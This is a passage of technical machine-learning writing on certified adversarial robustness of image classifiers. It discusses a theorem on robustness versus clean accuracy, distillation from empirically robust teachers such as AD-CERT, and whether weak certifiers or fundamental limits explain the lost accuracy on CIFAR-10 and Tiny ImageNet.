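A theorem in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) supports part of the second view. It states that for some distributions, every robust classifier must ignore features that an ordinary classifier could use to reach higher clean accuracy. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1. One feature is also +1 or −1 and equals the label 90% of the time. Another 400 features are independent normal numbers with mean 0.1y and standard deviation 1. Each of these is only weakly related to the label, but the sign of their average matches it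 97.7% of the time. An attacker who can move every feature by 0.2 can change their means to −0.1y, which reduces that accuracy to 2.3%. A classifier that uses only the first feature is 90% accurate with or without the attack.

This trade-off applies to all robust classifiers, certifiable or not. It may explain why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, but it does not explain why certified training lowers it much further, unless stronger attacks would remove much of the teacher's apparent robustness. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, new attacks would have to lower the teacher's accuracy under attack by more than six points before it was provably less robust than AD-CERT's student.

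In principle, a network does not have to compute a simpler function to be provably robust. Baader and colleagues' approximation theorem shows that any robust teacher whose margins are bounded away from zero has a near-copy that intervals can certify. That near-copy might be far too large to build, so a limit could still exist for networks of practical size.

Once a student network is trained, a weak certifier lowers its certified accuracy only slightly. A perfect certifier could raise the AD-CERT student's certified accuracy by at most 3.31 points at 2/255 and 0.85 at 8/255. Weak certifiers do more harm during training, which has to shape the network to suit the certifier. Clean and certified accuracy both rose at 2/255 once branch and bound let developers put less weight on interval bounds.

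Better training has also improved clean accuracy, certified accuracy and accuracy under attack together, without a new architecture or certifier. At the small radii, distillation raised all three for CC-IBP, with accuracy under attack rising by 2.30 points on Tiny ImageNet and 1.59 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Earlier training methods had evidently not reached the limit of what a certifiable CNN7 can do. At these radii, weak tools are the better-supported explanation for much of the lost accuracy.

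At 8/255, distillation raised CC-IBP's clean accuracy by about a point but had no clear effect on accuracy under attack or certified accuracy. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limits at this radius, since other kinds of network do better. SortNet, for example, has higher clean and certified accuracy than AD-CERT's student, so the student's scores are not a limit for certifiable classifiers in general.

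SortNet's clean accuracy is almost 19 points below that of AD-CERT's teacher. No network in these comparisons has both a certified accuracy above 35% at 8/255 and a clean accuracy above 63%, although their designs and certifiers differ widely. This could be because provable robustness requires simpler functions, or because all the certifiers need tight bounds on how much the output can change. A single certified network with the teacher's clean accuracy would show that the tools cause the limit, but more failed attempts could not prove that no such network exists.
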